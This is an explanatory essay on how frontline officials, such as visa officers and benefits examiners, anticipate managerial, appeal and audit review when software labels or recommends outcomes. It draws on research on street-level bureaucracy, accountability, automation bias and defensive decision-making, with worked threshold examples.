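# How Frontline Officials Anticipate Review When Digital Systems Make or Support Decisions

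## What does it mean for a frontline official to anticipate review?

Anticipated review is an official's expectation, when deciding a case, that someone or something may check, approve or reverse the decision. This expectation can change even decisions that nobody ever checks. In an invented example, a visa officer receives a visitor visa application that the department's software has labelled high risk. She reads the bank statements, the employer's letter and the record of two earlier trips from which the applicant went home on time, and on that evidence she would grant the visa. But she knows that under the office's rule, a refusal closes the file, while a grant goes to a manager who will want to know why she departed from the label. The rule resembles one that the British Home Office once attached to a real sorting tool.

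Suppose the official refuses, in line with the software's label. An observer can't tell why from the decision alone. She may have come to believe the software over the papers. She may have believed the papers but wanted to avoid the manager's questions. Or she may have thought the case was close and expected an appeal to correct a wrong refusal. Only the second and third reasons involve review, and they call for different remedies. Making it less burdensome to disagree with the software would help if she wanted to avoid the manager's questions, but would do little if she was relying on an appeal.

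The visa officer is a frontline official, a public employee who decides individual cases. Researchers call such people street-level bureaucrats, a term from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) defined them as public service workers who deal directly with citizens and have "substantial discretion in the execution of their work". His examples include teachers, police officers, judges and social workers. Discretion is the room to choose between lawful outcomes. The visa officer has it because the rules would allow either a grant or a refusal on these papers, whereas a clerk who must return every unsigned form has none on that point.

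Her decision is also semi-automated, meaning that a system scores, sorts or recommends and a person formally decides. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025), a study of four fields of Danish administration, describes a continuum from software that only lays out the data or suggests the next procedural step, through software that suggests decisions, to software that issues decisions alone. One agency can use several of these arrangements at once. In three of the Danish fields (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), the software issued 70 to 80 percent of decisions without an official's involvement. It passed complex cases and cases with missing data to an official, who carried out the steps it suggested and handed the case back. In the fourth field, which deals with people returning to work after long illness, officials handled every case.

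### Why small adjustments add up to policy

When officials habitually refuse applications out of caution, the effects extend beyond individual applicants. Lipsky argued that frontline officials make policy in two connected ways: they have wide discretion over the people in front of them, and their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. If most visa officers refuse doubtful cases, the country has a strict visa regime even if the legislature intended a generous one.

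Lipsky argues that managers cannot abolish this discretion, because the work involves situations too complicated to script and because the public wants some allowance for individual circumstances. Adding rules does not eliminate it either. Welfare regulations in the America he described were so voluminous, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic of them. He also gives the example of a Boston Housing Authority reform that failed when frontline staff applied it. In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, the authority adopted a rule that applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many employees disliked the rule. Those who wanted to favour particular applicants, often the elderly white tenants whom the authority had traditionally served, stretched the exceptions, told favoured people how to qualify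 as emergencies, and found some lost files but not others.

If policy is the sum of many decisions, then an expectation of review that slightly shifts each decision also changes policy, even though no legislature or minister has approved the change.

### Influence that leaves no trace

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in general terms in the 1930s, when writing about the power of parliaments and public opinion. He began with a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how far public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought counting such reversals was the wrong way to measure influence. Officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves,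 and they rarely had to retreat because they usually guessed right.

From this Friedrich drew what is now usually called the law of anticipated reactions. If an observer can find even one case where someone forced decision-makers to reverse a decision, that person probably influences many of their other decisions too, because decision-makers adjust beforehand.

Friedrich's law makes it hard to judge a system of review by its visible results. Suppose the visa manager overturns two grants in every thousand. The manager may be signing whatever arrives, or the officers may have learned which grants would fail and stopped sending them up. The count of reversals would be the same in both cases, and only a comparison with what the officers would have decided without the manager could distinguish them. The law is also a claim about likelihood, and it is easy to abuse, because someone determined to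 find hidden influence can always treat the absence of evidence as a sign of it. The official's guess about the reviewer doesn't have to be correct, either. A manager who would have approved a visa still causes a refusal if the officer refuses it because they expect the manager to overturn a grant.

Administrators have long tried to use this effect on purpose. Lipsky describes audits as a way to threaten sanctions after the fact "in anticipation of which it is hoped future behavior will be modified". He doubted that audits reliably changed behaviour, but he saw that they could push it in one direction. Under President Nixon, the federal welfare department audited local offices for errors in accepting claimants but did not audit rejections. Welfare workers therefore had a reason to avoid mistakes in a claimant's favour but no matching reason to avoid wrongful refusals. The visa office in the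 example has the same imbalance, but it comes from a software label rather than an audit rule.

### From the street to the screen to the system

The officials Lipsky described met people across a desk and kept paper files. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how such work changed as agencies computerised, and its best example is the Dutch student grant. Officers of the old grants department knew many of their students, telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and judged need as they saw fit. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. If the department head saw a student drive up to the office, he or she might conclude that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. The main restraint on the officers was the line chief, who had to sign off on decisions. This is the street-level bureaucracy, in which officials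 judge each case and computers, if there are any, store the records.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to hold data and print letters. Automating one step forced the department to standardise the steps before it, which left officers less room for judgment. By the early 1980s officers were still formally responsible for every application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice officers "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law completed the screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. From about 1996 the typists began to disappear too, because applicants entered their own data. In this last form, the system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases, and the choices that shape outcomes are made by the designers who turn statutes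 into code.

Anticipated review matters most in the middle stage of this history, when an official at a screen can still disagree with the software and the system records the disagreement. Once the software issues decisions alone, the only officials left to anticipate review are those who handle objections and exceptions. Bovens and Zouridis present the button-pressing officers of the early 1980s as having lost their discretion to rules and templates, which may fully explain why they accepted the software's recommendations. But the record would look the same if the officers had occasionally disagreed and thought it imprudent to say so.

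*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, but a rule in code softens only when someone redesigns the system. It also argues that requiring a human to oversee the output does not restore the old flexibility, and that the overseer may lend legitimacy to the results instead of correcting them. The argument includes no estimate of how often this happens.

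In a follow-up eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found that agencies had linked their systems into chains. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the data pass to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer decided 77 percent of child benefit claims in 2014. The result then goes to another body, which calculates a means-tested supplement. Discretion had spread to software developers, who proposed new links and applications, and to data analysts, who looked for patterns of fraud and error. Frontline officials also kept some discretion, because in legally complicated fields they could still steer an outcome through the information they entered.

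Zouridis and his co-authors make two other points that bear on the visa officer. First, software increasingly chooses which cases a person sees at all. About 90 percent of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year went through automatically, while fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for an official. Someone who receives one of those files already knows that the system has flagged it as suspect. Second, they limit their claims to large "production agencies" such as tax and social security offices, and make none about courts, police or social work. The theory therefore doesn't cover bail and child protection, where a person with real discretion still sees the score when deciding.

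### Who reviews, and where the software comes in

A reviewer may be a superior, a court or appeal body, an auditor, or an automated check. Dutch officials faced most of these before computers mattered much. Bovens and Zouridis list the superior's signature, the referral of unusual cases up the hierarchy, the legal adviser who checked welfare decisions before they went out, formal objections, and the administrative court.

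What an official expects from each depends largely on which mistakes it can see.

| Reviewer | What usually sets off the review | Mistakes it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | An office rule, or an unusual case | Those in decisions the rule lets through |
| Court or appeal body | A complaint by the person affected | Wrongful grants, since the winner does not complain |
| Auditor | A sample or a chosen category of closed cases | Those outside the category |
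| Automated check | Every case, or every case of a coded type | Anything absent from the data |

An official usually has several reviewers in mind at once. *Street-level bureaucracy and public accountability* (2007) stresses that frontline workers act within a "micro-network of relations", and the members of such a network can want opposite things. A visa officer's manager examines grants, for example, while a tribunal examines refusals if the applicant has a right of appeal. The officer gives more weight to one or the other depending on how likely each is to look and what each can do to her. Formal models set out this calculation in detail.

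The system can act before, during or after the decision. It can recommend an outcome beforehand, as the high-risk label does. It can also require reasons during the decision. When the officer clicks "grant", a box opens that she must fill before the file will move. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules*, a commentary on American administrative law, argues that software of this kind can bind officials without commanding anything, by making a different lawful result harder to reach. After the decision, the system can flag a departure from the default for a manager or replace the outcome. Some designs instead limit how often officials can depart from the default. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) models an official who has a fixed number of these departures, or overrides, to use over a period.

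An official who relies on later review to correct mistakes may overestimate what it can fix. Zouridis and colleagues report that the software in the Dutch benefit and tax systems had trouble applying corrected decisions retroactively. Once a wrong decision had become a code in the data, staff could not delete it and could only add a note that it was inaccurate. By then, other agencies in the chain might have acted on the decision.

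Anticipating review is different from automation bias and selective adherence. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, and it can occur without any reviewer. Selective adherence means following a recommendation mainly when it fits what one already believed. The visa officer who refuses an application to avoid her manager's check may show neither. She has read the evidence, thinks the label is mistaken, and would grant the visa if the check were removed. Researchers have not always looked for officials like her. In *How Context Matters*, a study of welfare caseworkers, Sztandar-Sztanderska observes that earlier work on over-reliance concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected the circumstances in which staff oversee automated systems.

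### What digital systems add to an old hierarchy

Superiors checked decisions long before there was software, and Lipsky's account of why those checks worked badly explains most of what is new about digital review. Officials decided with no one present to second-guess them. They also wrote the records on which any later audit would depend, and did so "sketchily and defensively". Supervisors could not watch everything closely. As Lipsky wrote of police departments, "If everything is scrutinized, nothing is scrutinized." Supervisors therefore had to choose what to watch, and staff could infer from those choices what was not being watched.

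A digital case system weakens each of these protections. It can log who opened each case, what they entered and when they decided. Because it also holds a recommendation for each file, it can detect disagreement automatically by comparing two fields, whereas a manager had to reread a paper file to find out whether he would have decided differently. This makes it practical to check every departure from the recommendation, where an audit could cover only a sample. For the visa officer, the chance that someone notices a grant against the label rises from slight to nearly certain. The chance that someone notices a mistaken refusal hardly changes, because a refusal agrees with the label and the system doesn't flag it.

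Lipsky pointed out that reviewers can use records to confirm that a social worker asked the required questions, but not to establish that the action suited the person. Logs have the same limit. A reviewer can easily check whether the officer agreed with the software, but finding out whether she was right still requires someone to read the bank statements and the employer's letter. Even when the log shows agreement, the officer may not have deferred to the software, because officials in some systems can still influence the information entered. An officer who wants to grant the visa without having to discuss the decision may find it easier to change the software's label, by entering the applicant's job under a safer heading, than to overrule it. The log will then show agreement, even though she chose the heading to get the result she wanted.

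## Why would the prospect of review change a decision?

An officer may enter an applicant's job under a safer heading to avoid a conversation with her manager. More generally, the prospect of review can change decisions through four mechanisms. The first is conformity with the reviewer, where officials decide as they think the reviewer would. The second is avoiding the effort of disagreement, where they go along with the software because departing from it takes time and explaining. The third is protection from blame, where they go along with the software to have cover if the case later goes wrong. The fourth is reduced care, where they read the file less carefully because someone else will read it after them.

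A measure aimed at one of these responses to review can worsen another. If a manager starts to reprimand officers for every mistake he corrects, those who relied on him to catch errors will probably read more carefully, but those who already feared blame will have another reason to refuse doubtful cases.

### Deciding as the reviewer would

The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that people who expect to have to justify themselves look for the easiest answer their audience will accept. If they know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, they adopt that view without weighing the matter. If they don't know, they think harder because they have to imagine objections and prepare for them. If they have already taken a position, they put most of their effort into defending it.

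Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. The researchers promised one group complete confidentiality. They told the rest to expect a recorded conversation justifying their opinions to another participant, whom they described as a consistent liberal, as a consistent conservative, or not at all. Participants also wrote down their private thoughts, either before or after marking their opinions on a scale, and the researchers scored how complex those thoughts were. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored lower than someone who considered how the question looked to victims and to criminals and worked out when the penalty might still be right.

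The results supported all three predictions. People who knew their partner's politics shifted their stated opinions toward their partner's views, people who faced a partner whose politics they didn't know thought in more complex and self-critical ways, and people who had already committed themselves mostly justified their positions.

The partner in this experiment was another participant with no power over anyone's career, so a manager who signs off on decisions might produce more conformity. But an official has a file of evidence, such as bank statements, that people giving an opinion on the death penalty do not have, and this may hold the official back from simply agreeing. Professionals also seem to be susceptible. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information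 acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

Accountability can weaken biases, strengthen them or leave them unchanged. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) is a broad review of research on when each happens, including the contrast between known and unknown audiences. Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

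This suggests that the software's label can affect the visa officer's decision even if she doesn't treat it as evidence. Without the label, she would have to guess how her manager will interpret the bank statements, and on Tetlock's account the guessing would make her read them more critically. When "high risk" appears on both their screens, she can assume that he will start out favouring refusal. The timing of her explanation probably matters too, because if she has to give reasons only after she has clicked "refuse", she is likely to defend the refusal.

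### Yes men without fear or flattery

Conformity can also arise when a supervisor is only trying to reward hard work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows this with an economic model, which the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains in plain terms. A boss wants to estimate some number, and an employee can produce a better estimate by working harder. The boss also has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can't reward accuracy directly, so he can reward the employee only for coming close to his own estimate.

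This works as long as the employee has no idea what the manager thinks, because her best way to get close to his estimate is then to find the truth, which his estimate loosely follows. Once she has a hint of his opinion, she can do better by shading her report towards it. Suppose she is estimating the chance that a visitor will overstay. Her own work points to 20 percent, but she gathers that the manager thinks it is about 60 percent. If she reports 40, she looks more competent to him, but he loses part of what she found out.

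Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up performance pay, because an employee who gains nothing by agreeing with his boss is free to be honest. The desire to conform is also likely to make organisations more centralised, since a boss who mostly hears his own opinions repeated has little reason to leave decisions to his employees.

The model assumes that nobody ever learns the truth, which is the case in much frontline work. When the visa officer refuses someone, nobody can find out whether that person would have overstayed, so her refusal can be compared only with somebody else's opinion. In a *Comment* on Prendergast's article, the economist Walter Block (2001) argued more broadly that the real problem of yes men lies in government, because a firm that rewards them loses money while an agency has no such signal. Block offers no measurements, and agencies do get some feedback,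 for example from appeals. Software can supply the hint that Prendergast's employee needs. If the manager relies on the label, an officer who sees it has a good idea of his estimate.

### When disagreement has a price

An official may follow the software to avoid the personal consequences of departing from it, even if she has no wish to please the reviewer. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default. A designer decides when the software will recommend a safe or a risky action. A decision-maker sees the recommendation, adds information that only she has, and chooses. For a visa officer, refusing is the safe action and granting is the risky one. She dislikes the same errors as her agency, but she also incurs an extra loss when she goes against the recommendation.

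The effect on her decisions follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the applicant is ineligible, as the officer judges it after reading everything, including the software's label. Suppose that granting a visa to an ineligible person costs 10 and refusing an eligible one also costs 10. The expected cost of granting is then 10p, and the expected cost of refusing is 10(1 − p). She refuses when granting is the more costly choice:

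10p > 10(1 − p), which gives p > 0.5.

This switching point is her decision threshold, the strength of evidence at which she changes from one outcome to the other. Now suppose the software puts a red flag on files it rates as high risk, and that granting against a red flag costs her an extra 4 in forms, delay and explanations. She refuses when

10p + 4 > 10(1 − p), which gives p > 0.3.

If the software puts a green flag on low-risk files, and refusing against a green flag costs an extra 4, she refuses only when

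10p > 10(1 − p) + 4, which gives p > 0.7.

Suppose an officer judges two applicants, one with a red flag and one with a green, equally likely to be ineligible, at p = 0.5. For the red-flagged applicant, granting has an expected loss of 5 + 4 = 9 and refusing has an expected loss of 5, so she refuses. For the green-flagged applicant the figures are reversed, so she grants. Her probability estimates already include any information the flags provide, so the decisions differ only because of the penalty for disagreeing with a flag. The flag also determines the decision for every other applicant whose probability of ineligibility she puts between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, she makes the same decision she would have made without the penalty.

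The number of people this affects depends on how many cases are doubtful. McLaughlin and Spiess find that the distortion matters most where errors are likely whatever the official does. An official who can establish the truth from the file has little reason to defer to the flag.

In their model, raising the extra cost always makes the official agree with the software more often, and it leaves the agency with worse decisions, or at best no better ones, because the official's own knowledge goes unused. If the cost is high enough and the software weak enough, the agency would do better to give no recommendation. This result assumes that the official and the agency weigh the two errors alike. If they don't, the extra cost can help. For example, an officer who counts each wrongful grant as 30 instead of 10 refuses whenever p exceeds 0.25 if there is no extra cost. An extra cost of 4 for refusing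 against a green flag moves her threshold to 0.35, closer to the 0.5 that the agency wants. But the same cost for granting against a red flag moves it to 0.15, further away.

McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest changes to the software. It could less often give the recommendation that distorts decisions, or it could return "don't know" for uncertain cases. If a "don't know" carries no penalty, a designer can always find a rule under which the official does at least as well as she or the software would alone. The designer could also withhold middling risk scores. This loses some information, but it leaves the official free to use her own information in the cases where the score would have been least informative.

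### Cover for when things go wrong

Forms and explanations take the official the same effort whether or not she was right. Blame comes later, and only if a decision turns out badly and someone notices. The main model is closer to blame, because the official faces the extra penalty only when she departs from the recommendation and is wrong. For a red flag, she refuses when (10 + 4)p > 10(1 − p), which gives p > 10/24, or about 0.42. For a green flag, the threshold is 14/24, or about 0.58.

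| Flag on the file | No extra cost | Extra 4 for any departure | Extra 4 only if the departure proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Green | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

In this example, blame changes the threshold less than paperwork does, because the official may never be blamed. The two also differ when she knows that a red-flagged applicant is eligible. If departing from the flag always carries a burden of more than 10, she will refuse the applicant anyway. Blame for mistakes, however severe, can't make her do that, because she knows that granting the application would not be a mistake.

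In practice, one kind of error brings more blame than the other. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape scrutiny because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. The visa officer's wrongful refusals are just as easy to miss. If only grants against red flags can bring blame, her threshold for refusal falls to 0.42 on red-flagged files and stays at 0.5 on the others, so she refuses more applications overall.

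An official may be reluctant to depart from a recommendation even when her office wouldn't penalize a mistake. Psychologists have found that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain and judge both against a reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommendation serves as that reference point, a decision-maker behaves exactly as if she faced a penalty for mistaken departures. In the visa example, an officer who weighs losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains would have thresholds of 0.42 and 0.58 even if no one would review her decision or blame her for it. Thresholds alone therefore can't show that an official is worried about review.

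### Leaving it to the next person

Review can also change how much work an official does before deciding. Suppose a careful check of a file takes an official 1 unit of time and effort and lowers the chance of an error from 0.20 to 0.05. If an error is as bad for her as losing 10 units, the check saves her 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units on average. This is more than the 1 unit it takes, so she does the check.

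Suppose a reviewer now silently fixes half of all errors. Half of the mistakes the check would prevent no longer matter to the officer, so the check's gain falls to 0.75 and she drops it. She then gets 20 files in 100 wrong, and the reviewer fixes 10 of them. Adding the reviewer has doubled the number of applicants who end up with a wrong decision, from 5 in 100 to 10. The officer saves some time, which the agency may value, but this doesn't help the applicants.

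The result changes if the officer loses something when she is corrected. Suppose that she loses 4 each time the reviewer fixes an error, because the manager sends the file back or because she is embarrassed. Of the errors that a check would prevent, half would have led to a loss of 10 and half to a loss of 4, so the check gains her 0.15 × (5 + 2) = 1.05. That is just enough to make her check again. She again gets 5 files in 100 wrong, and the reviewer fixes half of those.

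Even so, the officer has less reason to be careful than she had with no reviewer, since 1.05 is less than 1.5. In this calculation, review strengthens the incentive to take care only if being corrected is worse for the official than making an error that goes uncorrected. That seems unlikely for a conscientious officer who worries about every wrong decision, but quite plausible for one who never hears what became of the people she refused, because a correction may be the only consequence of an error she ever experiences. The same review could therefore make the first officer less careful and the second more careful. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) describes both pressures and found no evidence that tennis officials became less accurate overall once players could challenge their calls.

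### What officials did before the software

In the United States, state disability examiners make the first decision on claims for federal disability benefits without meeting the claimant, and both their approvals and their denials can be reviewed. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reviewers check half of the claims that examiners approve before the award takes effect. Claimants who are turned down can appeal, and the case may reach an administrative law judge. *Social Security Administration Disability Discrepancies* (Woehl, 2015) describes benefits as hard to win at the first stage and easier to win before a judge.

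*Understanding Street-Level Bureaucrats' Decision Making* (Keiser, 2010) found that disability examiners' decisions varied with the agency goals they favoured, how quickly they worked, and their perceptions of others in the system. It found no evidence that examiners' opinions of claimants explained their decisions when they had no face-to-face contact. The link with perceptions of others fits the idea that examiners have other decision-makers in mind, though it doesn't establish what they were trying to achieve. An examiner who thinks judges are too generous might refuse more claims to compensate, or allow more because she expects a judge to overturn her refusals anyway. An analysis in the Social Security Administration's own bulletin found signs that differences in quality control and management emphasis contributed to the gaps between levels, along with the subjective element in judging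 disability.

More direct evidence comes from asking officials whether they protect themselves. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers at six levels of a large German public administration. They defined a decision as defensive if the manager passed over the best option for the organisation and chose one that protected him or her from possible consequences. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80 percent reported at least one, and 17 percent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

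The managers' examples show several motives. In 35 percent of them, the manager wanted to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19 percent the manager gave in to pressure from superiors. One manager was fairly confident that an outside candidate would do a job better, but offered it to an internal candidate because superiors wanted that. This could be conformity or self-protection. Most managers did not consider legal consequences an important cause, whereas doctors often fear lawsuits.

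Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking for causes instead of someone to blame. The correlation was moderate, at 0.31, and everything that Artinger and colleagues measured explained only about 13 percent of the variation. They regard their figures as conservative because people may under-report defensive decisions, and because superiors passed the invitations to their subordinates, so a superior with something to hide could have withheld them. The respondents were managers describing their most important decisions, many of them about staff, so a visa or benefits officer who decides dozens of routine cases a week could be either more defensive or less defensive than they were.

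A later experiment gives some evidence of a cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) presented scenarios to 315 managers. Defensive decisions increased when people did not feel safe admitting failure and also lacked an authentic leader, one who was open and genuine with them. An authentic leader made up for a lack of safety, but did not reduce defensive decisions further where people already felt safe. UC Riverside's summary of the study, *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025), places the managers in a large German public administration and objects that the hypotheses concern correlation. That objection is too strong for an experiment, although managers may choose differently at work than in a scenario.

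An official who wants to protect herself can also do nothing. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the title phrase to describe officials avoiding useful decisions, or remaining inert, because they fear a personal loss. The visa officer could keep asking for more documents. She would not have gone against the red flag or wrongly refused anyone, and a count of grants and refusals would not include the applicant who is still waiting.

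### Telling the mechanisms apart

None of this evidence separates the four mechanisms cleanly. To do that, a researcher would need to change one feature of the review and hold the rest constant.

| Mechanism | Change one thing | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity with the reviewer | Let officials learn that the manager distrusts the software | Decisions move towards the manager's view and away from the flag |
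| Avoiding the cost of disagreement | Require the same form for agreeing as for departing | Departures from the flag rise, mostly in doubtful cases |
| Protection from blame | Stop tracing bad outcomes to the official who decided | Departures rise, mainly grants against a red flag |
| Reduced care | Have the reviewer fix errors without telling the official | Officials spend less time on each file and make more errors in both directions |

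If an official follows the flag because she believes it is right, she should keep following it even if the form, the manager's opinions or the tracing of outcomes changes.

An official may spend less time on a file because she is taking less care or because she is adopting the view she expects the reviewer to take, so time alone can't identify reduced care. A better test would use files with no flag and a reviewer whose opinion she can't guess, and it would record her original decision. Almog and colleagues point out that researchers may see decisions only after they have been corrected, which can make an official who has stopped checking look as accurate as one who still checks.

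Ordinary office reforms usually change several things at once. If the visa office stops requiring the manager's approval for grants, officers avoid the form and the conversation but lose his signature on the file. An officer who disliked the form will probably grant more visas against a red flag. A colleague who valued the signature as protection may grant fewer, so the office's overall rate of such grants could stay almost the same.

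## Is deference to a system trust in the machine or concern about being checked?

After dropping the manager's approval, the visa office would probably look first at its agreement rate, the share of cases in which the officer's decision matches the system's recommendation. This rate is easy to get from a case system, but it doesn't show why officers agree. A rate of 95 percent could result from an accurate tool, from automation bias, or from officers who often think the tool is wrong but don't want to argue with a manager about it.

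One difficulty is that the rate includes cases in which nobody gave way to the software. Let a be the share of files on which the officer, reading alone, would have chosen the outcome that the software recommends. On the remaining files she disagrees with it, and d is the share of those on which she gives way. Then

agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × d.

If officers in one office independently agree with the software in 95 percent of cases and never defer when they disagree, their agreement rate is 95 percent. The rate is the same in an office where officers independently agree in 75 percent of cases and defer in 80 percent of the rest, but there 20 of every 100 decisions go against the officer's own reading of the file. Telling the two offices apart requires finding out what the officers would have decided without the software, for example by recording a first judgment before the recommendation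 appears.

Even if an office knew d, it would know only how often its officers defer. To learn why they defer, it could remove all review but keep the software.

| Why officers agree with the software | Agreement once review is gone | Time spent on each file |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate and the papers bear it out | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Automation bias | Stays the same, or rises if review had kept officers alert | Stays the same or falls |
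| Avoiding the cost of disagreement | Falls, where officers already thought the software wrong | Changes little |
| Expecting a reviewer to catch mistakes | Falls, where a closer reading contradicts the software | Rises |

### How people treat a score when nobody will check them

An official who defers because she trusts the software should do so even when disagreeing has no consequences for her. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, approximated this condition in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of an invented secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The researchers described the score as 95 percent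 accurate and told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to follow the score or the evaluation.

The first experiment used 605 members of the public, a fairly realistic choice because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, 11.5 percent dismissed the teacher who scored lowest, compared with 11.9 percent of those who saw a consultants' score. In a second experiment with 904 people, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent. With the two samples pooled, the odds of following the score were 1.07 times as high when it came from an algorithm, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

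The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent followed the low score when it belonged to El Amrani and 8.6 percent when it belonged to a teacher with a typical Dutch name (odds ratio 1.50). The difference is significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on the stricter two-sided test (p = 0.08), so the evidence is only suggestive. There was no sign that an algorithm made the bias worse. The gap between the two names was wider for the consultants' score, though that difference may also be due to chance.

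For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021. The government had resigned weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. The civil servants followed the algorithm's score less often than the consultants' score (4.8 percent versus 8.6 percent, an odds ratio of 0.54). The effect of the name also reversed. Among the 1,203 participants of Dutch descent, 5.0 percent dismissed a low-scoring teacher named El Amrani and 8.3 percent dismissed a low-scoring teacher with a Dutch name.

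Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains both results. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm (6.9 percent) and the consultants (8.8 percent) was smaller and could be due to chance. The researchers also consider another explanation, that civil servants who had joined a panel linked to the government may have wanted to appear free of prejudice, although the survey promised them anonymity. If so, some of them were concerned about how others would judge their answers, even though the study had no reviewer.

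In the formula above, d was about 0.1 or lower in all three experiments. Participants who saw contrary evidence and had nothing to lose by disagreeing mostly disagreed. When officials in a real office defer to the system in most disputes, simple trust is therefore a less obvious explanation, but this doesn't establish that they fear review. Participants made a single decision about three people, with both pieces of evidence side by side in one table, whereas a visa officer has a queue and has to find the contrary evidence in the file herself. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that are usually right.

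Police officers in another Dutch experiment were similarly unwilling to let a system change their minds. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 street-level officers three similar scenarios in which a realistic mock system advised them on how to fence off the area around a crime. The researchers varied whether the advice matched the officers' intuitive professional judgment and whether the system explained it. Officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own judgment, and explanations did not affect their trust.

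An office staffed by such officers could have a high agreement rate even if the system changed hardly any decisions. In the experiment, explaining why the system disagreed with the officers did not lead them to reconsider, though people often hope explanations will do this. Nobody was going to ask these officers why they had ignored the system, however, and an explanation might be more useful to an official who has to give a manager reasons.

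### Deference without a reviewer, and review that reduces it

In flight simulators, people have deferred to automation far more often than the Dutch participants did, again with no special threat of review. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond, but it was wrong a few times. Skitka told the students that the aid was not fully reliable and that the gauges and map always were, so the right answer was clear whenever the aid conflicted with them.

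Six of the aid's instructions conflicted with the instruments, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid also failed to report six other events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Researchers call following a wrong instruction an error of commission and missing an unreported event an error of omission. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and the others to about 84.

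These students thought the machine's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they knew that the gauges were better. They still followed the machine, perhaps because they were busy with the joystick and it saved them from looking at the gauges. Deference that has nothing to do with review therefore doesn't always come from trust in the machine. An overloaded visa officer might go along with a label she considers unreliable.

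In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors, again with students and simulated flight tasks, by varying what the students had to answer for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Both kinds of accountability concerned results, so neither gave the students a reason to prefer the aid's answer to a correct answer of their own.

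The prospect of review can reduce deference to a system as well as cause it. If an office abolished review that had been reducing deference, officers might follow wrong recommendations more often. A manager who then took the higher agreement rate as a sign of growing confidence in the software would be mistaken.

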